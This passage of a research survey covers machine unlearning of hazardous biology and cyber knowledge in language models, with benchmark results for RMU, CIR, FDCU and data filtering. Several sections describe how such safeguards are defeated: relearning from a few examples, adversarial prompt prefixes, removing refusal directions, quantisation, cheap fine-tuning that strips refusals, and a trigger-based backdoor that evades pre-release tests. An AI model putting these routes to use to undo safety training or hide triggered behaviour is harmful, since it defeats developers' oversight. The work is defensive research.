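TOFU can't show whether these methods work on real dangers. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test for that purpose, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). The final version has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The questions cost more than $200,000 to develop.

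Publishing a list of dangerous questions would help attackers, so the public questions instead cover knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, lies close to it or forms one component of it. The researchers assume that a model that can't answer these questions probably can't help with the dangerous material either. To check this, they tested one model on 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Its accuracy was similar on the withheld and public questions, both before and after unlearning. This supports using proxy questions in biology, though the evidence comes from only one model and one unlearning method.

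A model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may know the separate facts without being able to combine them into a working plan.

Li and colleagues built the forget set from biology papers and from GitHub passages on offensive hacking. They did not train on the test questions, because they wanted methods that generalise from samples to a whole subject. But the biology papers included those that experts had used to write the questions, so the test is less independent than it may seem. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

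### Scrambling the activations

Li and colleagues also introduced a method called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). Like circuit breakers, it changes the model's activations instead of its answers. Let *a* be the activations of the model in training at one chosen layer and *a*₀ those of the frozen original. For a token *s* from the forget set and a token *r* from the retain set, the loss is

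*L* = ‖*a*(*s*) − *c* × *u*‖² + α × ‖*a*(*r*) − *a*₀(*r*)‖²,

averaged over the tokens. The vector *u* has length 1 and a direction chosen at random before training, and *c* sets how far along it the activations should go. The first term pushes the activations for hazardous text towards the same meaningless point, whatever the text is about. The second holds the activations for harmless text where they were. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it, but later layers then receive activations that they can't process properly.

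The first release of the method steered activations towards a direction associated with a novice's knowledge of the subject. Further experiments showed that the direction hardly mattered and that the benefit came from making the activations larger, so the researchers switched to a random direction.

The table gives percentage accuracy before and after unlearning. The last four columns come from MMLU, which also has four options per question.

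| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | All of MMLU | College biology | Virology | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 68.1 → 63.2 | 52.4 → 25.9 | 65.0 → 45.0 |
| Yi 34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 82.6 → 81.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

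Earlier methods did much worse on Zephyr. LLMU, which is based on gradient ascent, lowered the biology score by only 4.2 points but lowered MMLU by 13.4. It also reduced the model's conversation score from 7.33 to 1.00, the bottom of the scale. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) found that gradient ascent brought two models down to chance level on WMDP but also substantially reduced their MMLU scores.

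A model that knows nothing should still get about 25% of four-option questions right. Suppose that a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest. Its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so

*k* = (score − 25%) / 75%.

By this estimate, Zephyr knew 51.6% of the biology answers before unlearning and 8.3% afterwards, so about a sixth of the knowledge survived, rather than the half implied by the raw scores. On virology, the share fell from 36.5% to 1.2%. The remaining biology knowledge is unlikely to be luck, because a model that guessed on all 1,273 questions would score between about 22.6% and 27.4% in 95% of cases.

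The estimate measures only the knowledge a model shows on a multiple-choice test. A model that still held the facts, but whose activations were scrambled whenever the subject came up, would score the same as one that had lost them. Li and colleagues also found that further training could restore the cybersecurity score. Near-chance accuracy is therefore necessary for unlearning but doesn't prove that the model has lost the facts.

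### Imitating a model that never knew

RMU leaves a model confused about the forgotten subject. Asked an open question about it, Yi 34B produced strings of repeated words. Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), which Gandikota and colleagues developed, instead trains the model to write about the subject as if it were uninformed. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, give its target for a text *X* as

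*P*\*(*X*) = *P*(*X*) × (*P*(*c*⁺|*X*) / *P*(*c*⁻|*X*))^η.

*P* is the original model, *c*⁻ is a description of the unwanted concept, *c*⁺ is a description of an alternative, and η sets the strength. The method uses the model itself to assess which description fits a text better. Training then moves the model's probabilities towards *P*\* on the forget set and keeps them close to their original values on the retain set.

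Suppose *c*⁻ describes text by an expert and *c*⁺ text by a beginner. The model gives a specialist detail a probability of 0.6 and a vague remark 0.4. By its estimate, the detail is nine times as likely to come from the expert as from the beginner, and the remark is equally likely to come from either. With η = 1, the detail's 0.6 becomes 0.067 and the remark's 0.4 is unchanged. Rescaled to add up to one, the probabilities are 0.14 and 0.86. The model should therefore stay fluent but become vague. This is closer to the privacy ideal than scrambling is, although it depends on the model's ability to identify what an expert would write.

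### The cost to nearby knowledge

RMU's overall MMLU scores look good, but its virology scores fell almost to chance or below it for two of the three models. MMLU covers so many subjects that losing one barely changes the total. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU removes too much, including introductory virology. One reason may be that their retain set was general Wikipedia text, so no part of the training was aimed at preserving ordinary virology. They chose this text after finding that biology and computing texts made unlearning less effective.

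Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) measured this damage directly in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*. For each subject, they had GPT-5.2 write 100 harmless questions that were as close as possible to WMDP's hazardous ones. The table gives their biology results as percentages of correct answers.

| Model and method | Hazardous questions | All of MMLU | Harmless questions nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
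| Zephyr 7B, original | 65.9 | 58.7 | 98 |
| RMU | 31.7 | 57.6 | 47 |
| ELM | 26.6 | 52.8 | 28 |
| NPO | 25.3 | 42.3 | 26 |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 69.1 | 60.1 | 100 |
| RMU | 25.0 | 40.2 | 26 |
| ELM | 33.2 | 53.9 | 48 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 49.0 | 36 |

RMU lowered Zephyr's score by about one point on MMLU and by 51 points on the nearby questions. No human expert checked the biology questions, so some of them may be flawed. But an expert checked the cybersecurity set, where RMU lowered Zephyr's score from 96% to 46%. The original models scored nearly perfectly, which suggests that the questions are easier than the expert level Diamant and colleagues intended. If so, the models lost fairly basic knowledge during unlearning.

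RMU's small effect on general knowledge doesn't carry over to every model. On Llama 3, it removed the hazardous knowledge more completely but lowered the MMLU score by 20 points. NPO did a lot of damage to general knowledge on both models, even though its loss function prevents total collapse.

A low WMDP score is weak evidence that an unlearning method is good. *SAUL* (2026) compared methods on Zephyr that were all tuned to WMDP scores close to 25%, and found that their MMLU scores ranged from 41.4% to 54.2%.

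Unlearning too much could seriously affect users, because a student who asks about ordinary virology or an engineer trying to secure a network needs much of the knowledge that an attacker would want. Over-refusal causes a similar problem, but the model still has the knowledge, and the developer can adjust when the model shares it. A model that has unlearned too much may give a wrong answer without any sign that something is missing.

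### Changing only what is specific

Newer methods try to limit the damage. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises methods such as RMU for disturbing activations regardless of the features they encode, and proposes a more selective version. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, illustrate the problem by calculating the weight changes that would make a small Llama model forget that Paris is the capital of France, and comparing them with the changes for other facts. By this measure, the model would forget that Madrid is the capital of Spain 84% as strongly as the original fact. It would forget the original fact only 16% as strongly in Russian and 4% as strongly in Portuguese.

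The reason is that most of the activations at that point in the sentence encode general things, such as the idea of a capital or the grammar of the sentence. An update built from them damages every fact that relies on them. CIR removes the general part first:

1. It runs the model on the forget set and records two vectors for each layer it trains: the activations going in, and the gradient coming back from the layer's output. Ordinary training multiplies these to get the weight change.
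2. It finds the average of each kind of vector and its principal components, the directions in which the vectors vary most. Directions shared by many texts are unlikely to be specific to one fact.
3. It subtracts the average direction and then the components *v*ᵢ, so that an activation vector *a* becomes *a* − Σ(*a* · *v*ᵢ)*v*ᵢ. It does the same to the gradient.
4. It calculates the weight change from what is left.

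If an activation vector is (5, 1) and the first dimension is common to all biology texts, the method reduces the vector to (0, 1), so the update does not change the common dimension.

Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama 3.1 8B with 112 biology and 165 cybersecurity questions. They stopped unlearning once the model's prediction loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. At that limit, no other method lowered WMDP accuracy by more than one percentage point, so they let the loss rise by 3% for those methods. Even then, after an attempt to train the knowledge back in, CIR's reduction in biology accuracy was 80 times that of the next best method, circuit breakers. This ratio makes the result look more impressive than it is, because the lasting reduction from circuit breakers must have been about one point at most. But a large reduction with so little disruption is a considerable advance.

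The main doubt is about scale. The forget set had three short sentences for each question, and Sondej and Yang estimate that covering all hazardous biology and hacking would take orders of magnitude more facts. Existing collections contain mostly harmless text, so experts would have to write better ones, which would be dangerous to publish. Sondej and Yang also suspect that some WMDP questions are easy to guess, partly because the right answer is often the longest, so scores may stay above 25% even after the model has lost the knowledge.

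*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) refined the idea by weakening the common directions in proportion to their strength instead of deleting them. It computes these directions from the weight gradients in a single pass over the data. In Llama 3.1 8B, the 50 strongest directions in the activations for hazardous biology also accounted for 36.4% of the variation on ordinary biology text. These strong directions corresponded to words like "virus" and "the", and the weak ones to specialised details.

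All the methods in this comparison had to stop at the same small drift from the original model. With five example questions in the prompt, Llama answered 51.7% of WMDP biology questions correctly without unlearning, 51.1% after NPO, 29.4% after RMU and 0.1% after RepSelect. A model that didn't know the answers but picked one of the four options at random would score about 25%, far more than Llama did after RepSelect. Another model, Qwen3.5 9B, scored only 16.3% without any unlearning, which suggests that the test also counted answers outside the four options as wrong.

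Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure (FDCU), published in September 2026, restricts individual weights instead of directions. Its developers argue that unlearning often leaves the harmful knowledge intact and recruits other weights to suppress it. FDCU multiplies each weight's proposed change by two factors:

*M*₁ = 1/(1 + α*f*) and *M*₂ = 1/(1 + β*h*).

Here *f* measures how important the weight is for predicting the retain set. *h* is 0 if the weight currently helps produce the harmful answer and 1 if it doesn't. With the published settings, α = 50 and β = 20, a weight that promotes the harmful answer and doesn't matter for harmless text gets the full change. One that doesn't promote the harmful answer gets about 5% of it, which makes it hard to turn into a weight that suppresses the answer.

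The table shows results for Llama 3 8B Instruct, in per cent.

| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 37.6 | 35.4 | 59.3 |
| ELM | 32.2 | 27.2 | 61.6 |
| CIR | 32.4 | 27.9 | 62.5 |
| FDCU | 31.9 | 27.3 | 62.8 |

FDCU clearly beats gradient ascent, but its lead over CIR is too small to settle which is better, and ELM scores slightly lower than FDCU on cybersecurity. FDCU lowered MMLU scores by about half a point for the two Qwen models tested, but by almost four points for the Llama model, from the 66.6% Li and colleagues report for the original. Their description of the loss of general ability as nearly zero is therefore fair for the Qwen models but not for Llama.

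FDCU also reduced harmful answers in general when harmful responses were used as the forget set. Llama's refusal rate on jailbreak prompts rose from 79.6% to 93.9%. This rate comes from phrase matching, but harm scores assigned by a language model also fell, from 2.19 to 1.16 on a scale from 1 to 5. A model trained this way has learned to refuse more often, which is different from forgetting how to do something.

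*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, from November 2026, also reports lower WMDP scores than RMU on Llama 3 8B and Yi 34B, with slightly higher MMLU scores. These newer results look better than those of 2024, but MMLU can miss the kind of damage Diamant and colleagues found. RepSelect at least uses ordinary biology text as its retain set for biology, so its training accounts for related knowledge.

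### Use in products

Li and colleagues proposed that companies with closed models apply unlearning just before making a model available. Customers who fine-tune a private copy could restore hazardous knowledge, so the company would apply unlearning again before serving that copy. Most users would get the unlearned model, while virologists, security professionals and others whose identity and purpose the company had checked could use the original. This would spare some legitimate users the loss of related knowledge, but the company would have to decide which users are legitimate.

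This was a proposal, and it is unclear whether any frontier developer uses unlearning in a product. The experiments described here used open models, mostly with 3 to 9 billion weights, so they give little indication of how much general capability a frontier model would lose through unlearning.

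## Whether unlearned knowledge is gone

A model that scores near chance on WMDP may still have the facts, and an attacker may be able to recover them. According to *K-Bench* (2026), methods that change a model's weights generally rest on the assumption that its answers to held-out questions reveal whatever it still knows.

### What would count as removal

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition. Take a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let *Y* be the answer, θ the weights after training and *U*(θ) the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has removed the fact only if

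*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0,

where *I* is the mutual information, which measures how much the weights reveal about the answer. If the true date had been 1949 and the training data had said so, the weights after unlearning should look no different, apart from the randomness of training. Anything less is suppression. The weights still carry the answer, and someone may find a way to get it out.

Nobody can calculate whether a large model still holds unlearned knowledge, so researchers estimate it by attacking the model. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) sets a more practical standard. Ideally, the model should still not show the unwanted behaviour when people try to extract the knowledge, prompt it in a foreign language, or train it a little further. A model could pass all of these tests and still hold the facts, because tests cover only the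 attacks that someone has thought of.

### Retraining on some of the facts

In a relearning attack, someone briefly trains the unlearned model to bring the knowledge back. This is a poor test of whether the knowledge was removed if the training includes the answers, because the model may be learning them again. Measuring how fast the knowledge returns doesn't solve the problem, since nobody knows how long a model that never had the knowledge would take to learn it.

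Deeb and Roger designed a test that avoids this:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that are independent of one another, so that learning some of them doesn't help anyone guess the rest.
2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four-fifths of them, called *T*.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth, called *V*.

If unlearning had erased the facts, retraining on *T* couldn't bring back *V*, because *T* contains no information about *V*. But if unlearning only taught the model to withhold or garble facts of this kind, retraining on *T* may undo that training and bring back *V* too.

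They tried this on Llama 3 8B with dates of 20th-century events, questions from MMLU, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. In each case, they retrained on 628 facts and tested on 157. The unlearning methods were RMU, gradient ascent with training on a retain set, and training on wrong answers. Their measure was

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model on *V* after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model on *V* after the same retraining).

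The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three sets of facts, which the model had learned in pretraining. This somewhat overstates how much knowledge came back, because a model can score 25% by guessing. If the original model scored 65%, a model that knew nothing would still have a recovery rate of 38%. A rate of 88% would mean a score of 57.2%, or about 80% of the original knowledge once both scores are corrected for guessing. Most of the knowledge was therefore still in the weights. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on retained material fell to 25%, retraining brought back many of the forgotten dates.

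The results were different for facts that the researchers had taught the model, which were the birth years of invented people. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35%. Their accuracy after retraining was therefore also below 35%, close to the 31.2% for a model that had the same retraining but had never learned the birth years. Benchmarks such as TOFU also teach a model invented facts before unlearning them, so they may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for knowledge from pretraining. However, Deeb and Roger tried only one set of invented facts.

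A high recovery rate is strong evidence that knowledge survived, but a low one doesn't prove it is gone. An unlearning method could hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that uncovering *T* would leave *V* hidden. To see whether selective hiding could defeat their test, Deeb and Roger trained a model to withhold some people's birth years while giving other people's. Retraining raised accuracy on the withheld years from 35% to 83%, so the test worked even in this artificial case. The test doesn't work for skills such as programming, because training on one part of a skill improves the others.

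### Other ways to recover the knowledge

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, avoided teaching the model the answers in a different way, by retraining it on only ten examples from the retain set, which is unrelated to the hazardous material. They also tried attacks that leave the weights unchanged or delete a small share of them. The table shows Zephyr 7B's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, which was 64.4% before unlearning. For comparison, the last column shows a version they trained with DPO to refuse questions on these subjects.

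| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Reading answers from the inner layers | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Training on ten unrelated examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Removing directions from the activations | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Automated search for a prompt prefix | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Deleting selected weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |

Training on ten examples brought back nearly all of the RMU model's accuracy, and training on 1,000 fully restored the accuracy of all three models. RMU was the best at resisting attempts to read answers from the inner layers but the worst against the other four attacks. A researcher who had only tried reading the inner layers might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. NPO held up best against the other four attacks, but it lowered the MMLU score by 6 points, compared with 1 point for RMU.

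Łucki and colleagues conclude that unlearning mostly hides knowledge, much as refusal training does. The table supports this, since the same kinds of attack work on both. However, their attacker can inspect and change the weights, which outsiders can't do with a closed model. The scores may also exaggerate the practical danger. With the best prefixes, the RMU model picked the right letter more often, but its written answers were often wrong and overconfident.

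*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) tested a weaker attacker, who can only change the prompt and see the model's answers and their probabilities. Of eight unlearning methods, only ELM clearly failed. One kind of prompt change raised the ELM model's accuracy from about 30% to 57.3%, compared with 66.5% for the original model. Its low accuracy therefore depended on how the question was presented. With the changed prompt, simple classifiers could also predict the right answers from the model's activations.

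RMU held up well in these tests, even though Łucki and colleagues had recovered almost everything from an RMU model by other means. Resistance to changed prompts is therefore not good evidence that knowledge has been removed. Four of the other methods also held up, but the models trained with them had lost some general ability, which may partly explain their resistance. The tests also don't cover every attack people might try. Deeb and Roger cite earlier work in which handwritten attacks succeeded against RMU even though many automated ones had failed.

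Knowledge can also come back without an attacker. People often store a model's weights at lower precision so that it needs less memory, which is called quantisation. In a simple version, each weight *w* becomes

*Q*(*w*) = Δ × round(*w*/Δ), where Δ = max|*w*| / 2ᴺ⁻¹.

*N* is the number of bits for each weight, and the maximum is taken over a group of weights. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.8 and *N* is 4, so Δ is 0.1. If unlearning has moved a weight from 0.32 to 0.34, both values round to 0.3 and the change disappears. With 8 bits, Δ is 0.00625 and the two values stay different.

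Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested whether quantisation restores unlearned knowledge, using unlearning methods that try to preserve a model's usefulness. At full precision, the models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, but after 4-bit quantisation they retained 83%. The researchers explain this by arguing that these methods keep the weights close to their original values, so the rounding in quantisation removes many of the changes. Making larger changes to the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted knowledge reduced the problem, but the results depended heavily on the settings. The models had to forget news articles and Harry Potter books, so the percentages may not apply to hazardous knowledge.

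### Making unlearning last

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, adapt adversarial training to this problem. Instead of perturbing a prompt or the activations, they perturb the weights, as an attacker's retraining would. They look for the weights θ that minimise

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of *L*₁(θ + δ) + λ*L*₂(θ).

*L*₁ is the unlearning loss, which is high when the model still shows the unwanted knowledge, and *L*₂ is the loss on the retain set. The perturbation δ stands for the attacker's changes, and ρ limits their size. Finding the worst δ exactly would be slow, so the method takes one step in the direction that raises *L*₁ fastest. The first part of the objective then becomes approximately

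*L*₁(θ) + ρ‖∇*L*₁(θ)‖.

The second term penalises large gradients. If two models both have an unlearning loss of 1 but gradients of size 100 and 10, then with ρ = 0.01 their penalised losses are 2 and 1.1. Training therefore favours the second model, whose loss is flatter, so small changes to its weights restore less of the knowledge.

The table gives Zephyr's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions after NPO, with and without this flatness training. The attacker retrains the model on examples from the forget set.

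| Retraining | NPO | NPO with flatness training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% |
| 20 examples, one pass | 43% | 30% |
| 20 examples, three passes | 63% | 41% |
| 40 examples, one pass | 61% | 50% |
| 60 examples, one pass | 63% | 55% |

Flatness training slowed the recovery, but 60 examples still brought back about three-quarters of the lost accuracy. This was a weak attack, since anyone with the weights could use more examples or train for longer, and the method prepares the model only for small changes to its weights. Both models had also lost a lot of general ability, scoring 42% to 44% on MMLU, compared with 58% for the original Zephyr. Flatness training also protected against an automated search for adversarial prompts, which recovered none of the lost accuracy.

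Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation for why knowledge returns so quickly. Like CIR, their analysis splits the activations into principal components. Unlearning mostly changed the few strongest components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change there. It reversed much less of the change in the minor components. In their simplified mathematical model, the share of the change that relearning reverses in component *k* is about

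1 − exp(−*c*σₖ²*t*),

where σₖ² is the variance of the activations along that component, *t* is the number of retraining steps and *c* is a constant. By the time relearning has reversed 99% of the change in one component, it has reversed only about 4.5% in a component with a hundredth of the variance.

Xiao and colleagues therefore try to make unlearning act on the minor components. Before calculating the unlearning loss, they subtract the average direction and the strongest components from the activations. CIR removes similar directions from the weight updates, so the two methods can work together. They tested the methods on Llama 3.1 8B using Deeb and Roger's design. The table gives accuracy on the held-out hazardous questions, in per cent.

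| Method | Cyber, unlearned | Cyber, retrained | Biology, unlearned | Biology, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | – | 64.0 | – |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| RMU with minor components | 28.8 | 53.9 | 28.0 | 48.7 |
| CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| CIR with flatness training | 26.2 | 28.5 | 25.9 | 31.4 |
| CIR with minor components | 25.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

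On cybersecurity, retraining restored 90% of the accuracy that RMU had removed, but only 18% of what CIR with minor components had removed. CIR accounts for most of this improvement, as targeting minor components made little difference to RMU. But when Xiao and colleagues compared versions of CIR with almost the same accuracy before retraining, targeting minor components lowered the score after retraining from 38.9% to 32.6% on cybersecurity and from 29.6% to 25.4% on biology. They consider flatness training less reliable, but with CIR it gave the best cybersecurity result in the table. All three versions of CIR kept MMLU within a point of the original 65.1%, while RMU lowered it to 52.8% in the cybersecurity experiment and 45.5% in the biology one.

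This attacker was much more persistent than the one in Fan and colleagues' experiments. It retrained the model on 80% of the forget set for 100 passes, and the researchers recorded the model's highest smoothed accuracy. They also tested an attacker who has the original model and trains the unlearned one to reproduce its activations. Against CIR with minor components, this second attacker reached 28.7% accuracy on cybersecurity and 28.0% on biology.

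Deeb and Roger deliberately excluded training on the missing answers because they were testing whether the old knowledge survived. A real attacker could train the model on any relevant paper and wouldn't care whether this restored old knowledge or taught it afresh. The held-out sets were also small, with about 41 cybersecurity questions and 29 biology questions, so differences of a few points are uncertain. Xiao and colleagues didn't test changed prompts or quantisation. Quantisation may matter because their method changes the model so little that rounding could erase the changes.

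### Knowledge the model can regain

Suppose a method met Deeb and Roger's strict definition. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that the model could still help with the forbidden task, because language models can use information in their prompts. If *M* is the original model, *M*′ the unlearned one and *X* a request, then

*M*′(missing knowledge + *X*) ≈ *M*(*X*).

One example is a model that must not reason about tigers. Even if the developer removes the concept perfectly, the model still knows about cats, large animals and stripes, which it needs for other subjects. If a user describes a large striped cat, under any name, the model can reason about tigers again. Removing its knowledge of stripes might prevent this, but the model would then understand zebras less well.

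Unlearning the supporting facts could also do damage that is hard to predict. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, found that a model's internal representations of two people, brands or other entities can overlap even when the entities have no obvious connection. Unlearning one can then damage the model's knowledge of the other. They point out that someone could exploit this by making legitimate removal requests chosen to damage the model's knowledge of other entities. A developer who unlearned a wide range of supporting facts to prevent inference could cause similar damage by accident.

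*UnUnlearning* makes a conceptual argument without experiments, and the argument's strength depends on where the model gets the missing knowledge. An attacker who has to put it in the prompt must already have it, so unlearning has at least stopped the model from supplying it. A model that can search the web may find it without the attacker's help. The texts used for unlearning with WMDP came from biology papers and GitHub, so a search could find much of the same material. Inferring the missing facts from general principles is harder, but should become easier as models improve.

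Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need filters for prompts and answers, though they recognise that filters have limits too, since whether a request is harmful can depend on its context. They also object to relying on refusals, because a model that refuses to explain a particular recipe may reveal that the recipe is dangerous. Unlearning could avoid this if the model responded like someone who had never studied the subject, but RMU's gibberish might reveal the danger too.

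### Whether suppression is worth the cost

Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety may not require removing knowledge, and that making it hard enough to reach could be sufficient. That is a reasonable aim for a closed model, because users can't edit its weights or activations, and changing the prompt recovered little knowledge after most of the unlearning methods that Jang and colleagues tested. Shankar and colleagues agree that suppression can stop casual attempts to extract knowledge, but they don't think it will stop someone who searches systematically for a prompt that works.

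Refusal training also makes knowledge harder to reach, so unlearning is useful only if it adds to that protection. In Łucki and colleagues' experiments, attacks on the NPO model produced scores 3 to 10 points lower than the same attacks on the refusal-trained model, which is a modest benefit. RMU did worse than refusal training against four of the five attacks. A model with both unlearning and refusal training might be harder to attack than one with either alone, but these experiments tested them separately.

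Suppression is much less useful for open-weight models because one skilled person can restore the knowledge and upload the result for anyone else to download, just as people can already download Dolphin with its refusals removed. Ordinary users may also restore some of the knowledge by accident. Fan and colleagues found that retraining on unrelated material, such as news articles or mathematics problems, could weaken unlearning.

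Methods like CIR could make unlearned knowledge harder to recover, because even long retraining on much of the forget set restored relatively little of it. An attacker might then have to gather suitable texts and teach the model the subject again, which requires some knowledge of both the subject and machine learning. That could deter people who lack either, as long as nobody publishes a copy of the model with the knowledge restored.

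## Filtering training data and resisting later fine-tuning

Retraining can undo both refusal training and unlearning, usually with far less effort than the developer spent on safety training. Researchers have therefore tried to make safety harder to remove. Some keep dangerous text out of the training data, or confine what the model learns from it to weights that the developer can delete. Others train the model in advance to resist an attacker's retraining.

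### How little retraining it takes

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models, Llama 2 7B directly and GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of instructions that drew an answer with the worst rating.

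| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8 → 88.8 | 0.3 → 50.0 |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8 → 91.8 | 0.3 → 80.0 |
| 10 examples of obedience, none harmful | 0 → 87.3 | 0 → 72.1 |
| Alpaca, ordinary instructions | 5.5 → 31.8 | 0.3 → 16.1 |
| Dolly, ordinary instructions | 4.5 → 23.9 | 0.6 → 12.1 |

The starting figures vary because the researchers used a different system prompt with each dataset. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. None of the moderation tools the researchers tried, including GPT-4, flagged the obedience examples. The last two rows show that customers can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. Refusals are easy to lose partly because they are shallow.

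A company that runs the fine-tuning itself can reduce this effect by adding examples of refusals to the training data. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 refusals with the 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the worst-rated answers to 23.0% of test instructions instead of 91.8%, compared with 1.8% before fine-tuning. The company can also test the customer's model before putting it into service, but tests can miss harmful behaviour that depends on a secret trigger. One model the researchers trained gave the worst-rated answers to only 4.2% of plain instructions, but to 63.3% when the instructions included the trigger. The researchers told OpenAI about their results before publishing, so the service may have changed since.

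### Why open weights are the harder case

The developer of an open-weight model can't check what people train it on or recall copies already downloaded. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that filters on prompts and answers don't help, because an attacker who runs the model can leave them out. It also found little public evidence that leading developers of open models thoroughly test how dangerous their models become once someone removes the safeguards.

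The problem grows as open models improve. CBS News reports in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) that China has embraced open-weight models, and that researchers say this is narrowing its gap with the United States in AI. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues write in *TamperBench* (2026) that the best open models are only several months behind the best closed ones.

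Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights against nine attacks, most of which retrain the model. For each model and attack, they tried 40 settings. Among the resulting models that lost no more than 10% of their score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, they kept the one with the highest StrongREJECT score. Without the MMLU-Pro limit, an attack could appear to succeed by producing a model that agrees to everything but is too damaged to help.

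For each of the 21 models, at least one attack raised the score above 0.74 out of 1. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B with published defences, including circuit breakers and latent adversarial training. This result is a worst case over many attempts, but someone who has downloaded a model can make as many attempts as they like.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to stop models from learning hazardous biology in the first place by filtering it out of the pretraining data. Their filter has two stages:

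1. A program searches every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data. This cleared about 92% of documents at very little cost.
2. A small language model, fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads the rest and estimates whether each one contains hazardous knowledge. Documents above a chosen threshold are left out.

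The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with 500 billion in the main stage and 50 billion in a final stage that contained more scientific and instructional text. Their strong filter used only the blocklist and removed 8.42% of documents in the main stage and 9.36% in the final stage. The weak filter added the classifier in the final stage, which reduced the share removed there to 4.96%.

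Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that never shows the options side by side, on which the filtered models scored no better than chance. The filtered models' abilities outside biology showed no decline.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on WMDP's own biology documents to teach them the missing subject. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best defences added after pretraining had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breakers but did not bring back hazardous knowledge in the filtered models, because they had never learned it.

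This is not much training in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training data to be the bigger obstacle, since it might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. That is a guess based on the cost of building WMDP, and they note that nobody yet knows how good an attacker's data would have to be.

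Filtering also can't stop a model from using facts in its prompt, as Shumailov and colleagues had argued about unlearning. The researchers wrote 1,000 biology questions, and the filtered models did well when each question came with the abstract of a paper that contained the answer. Adding circuit breakers stopped the models from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences worked when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. But if a search engine can find the abstract, a person could find it too, so the model may add little.

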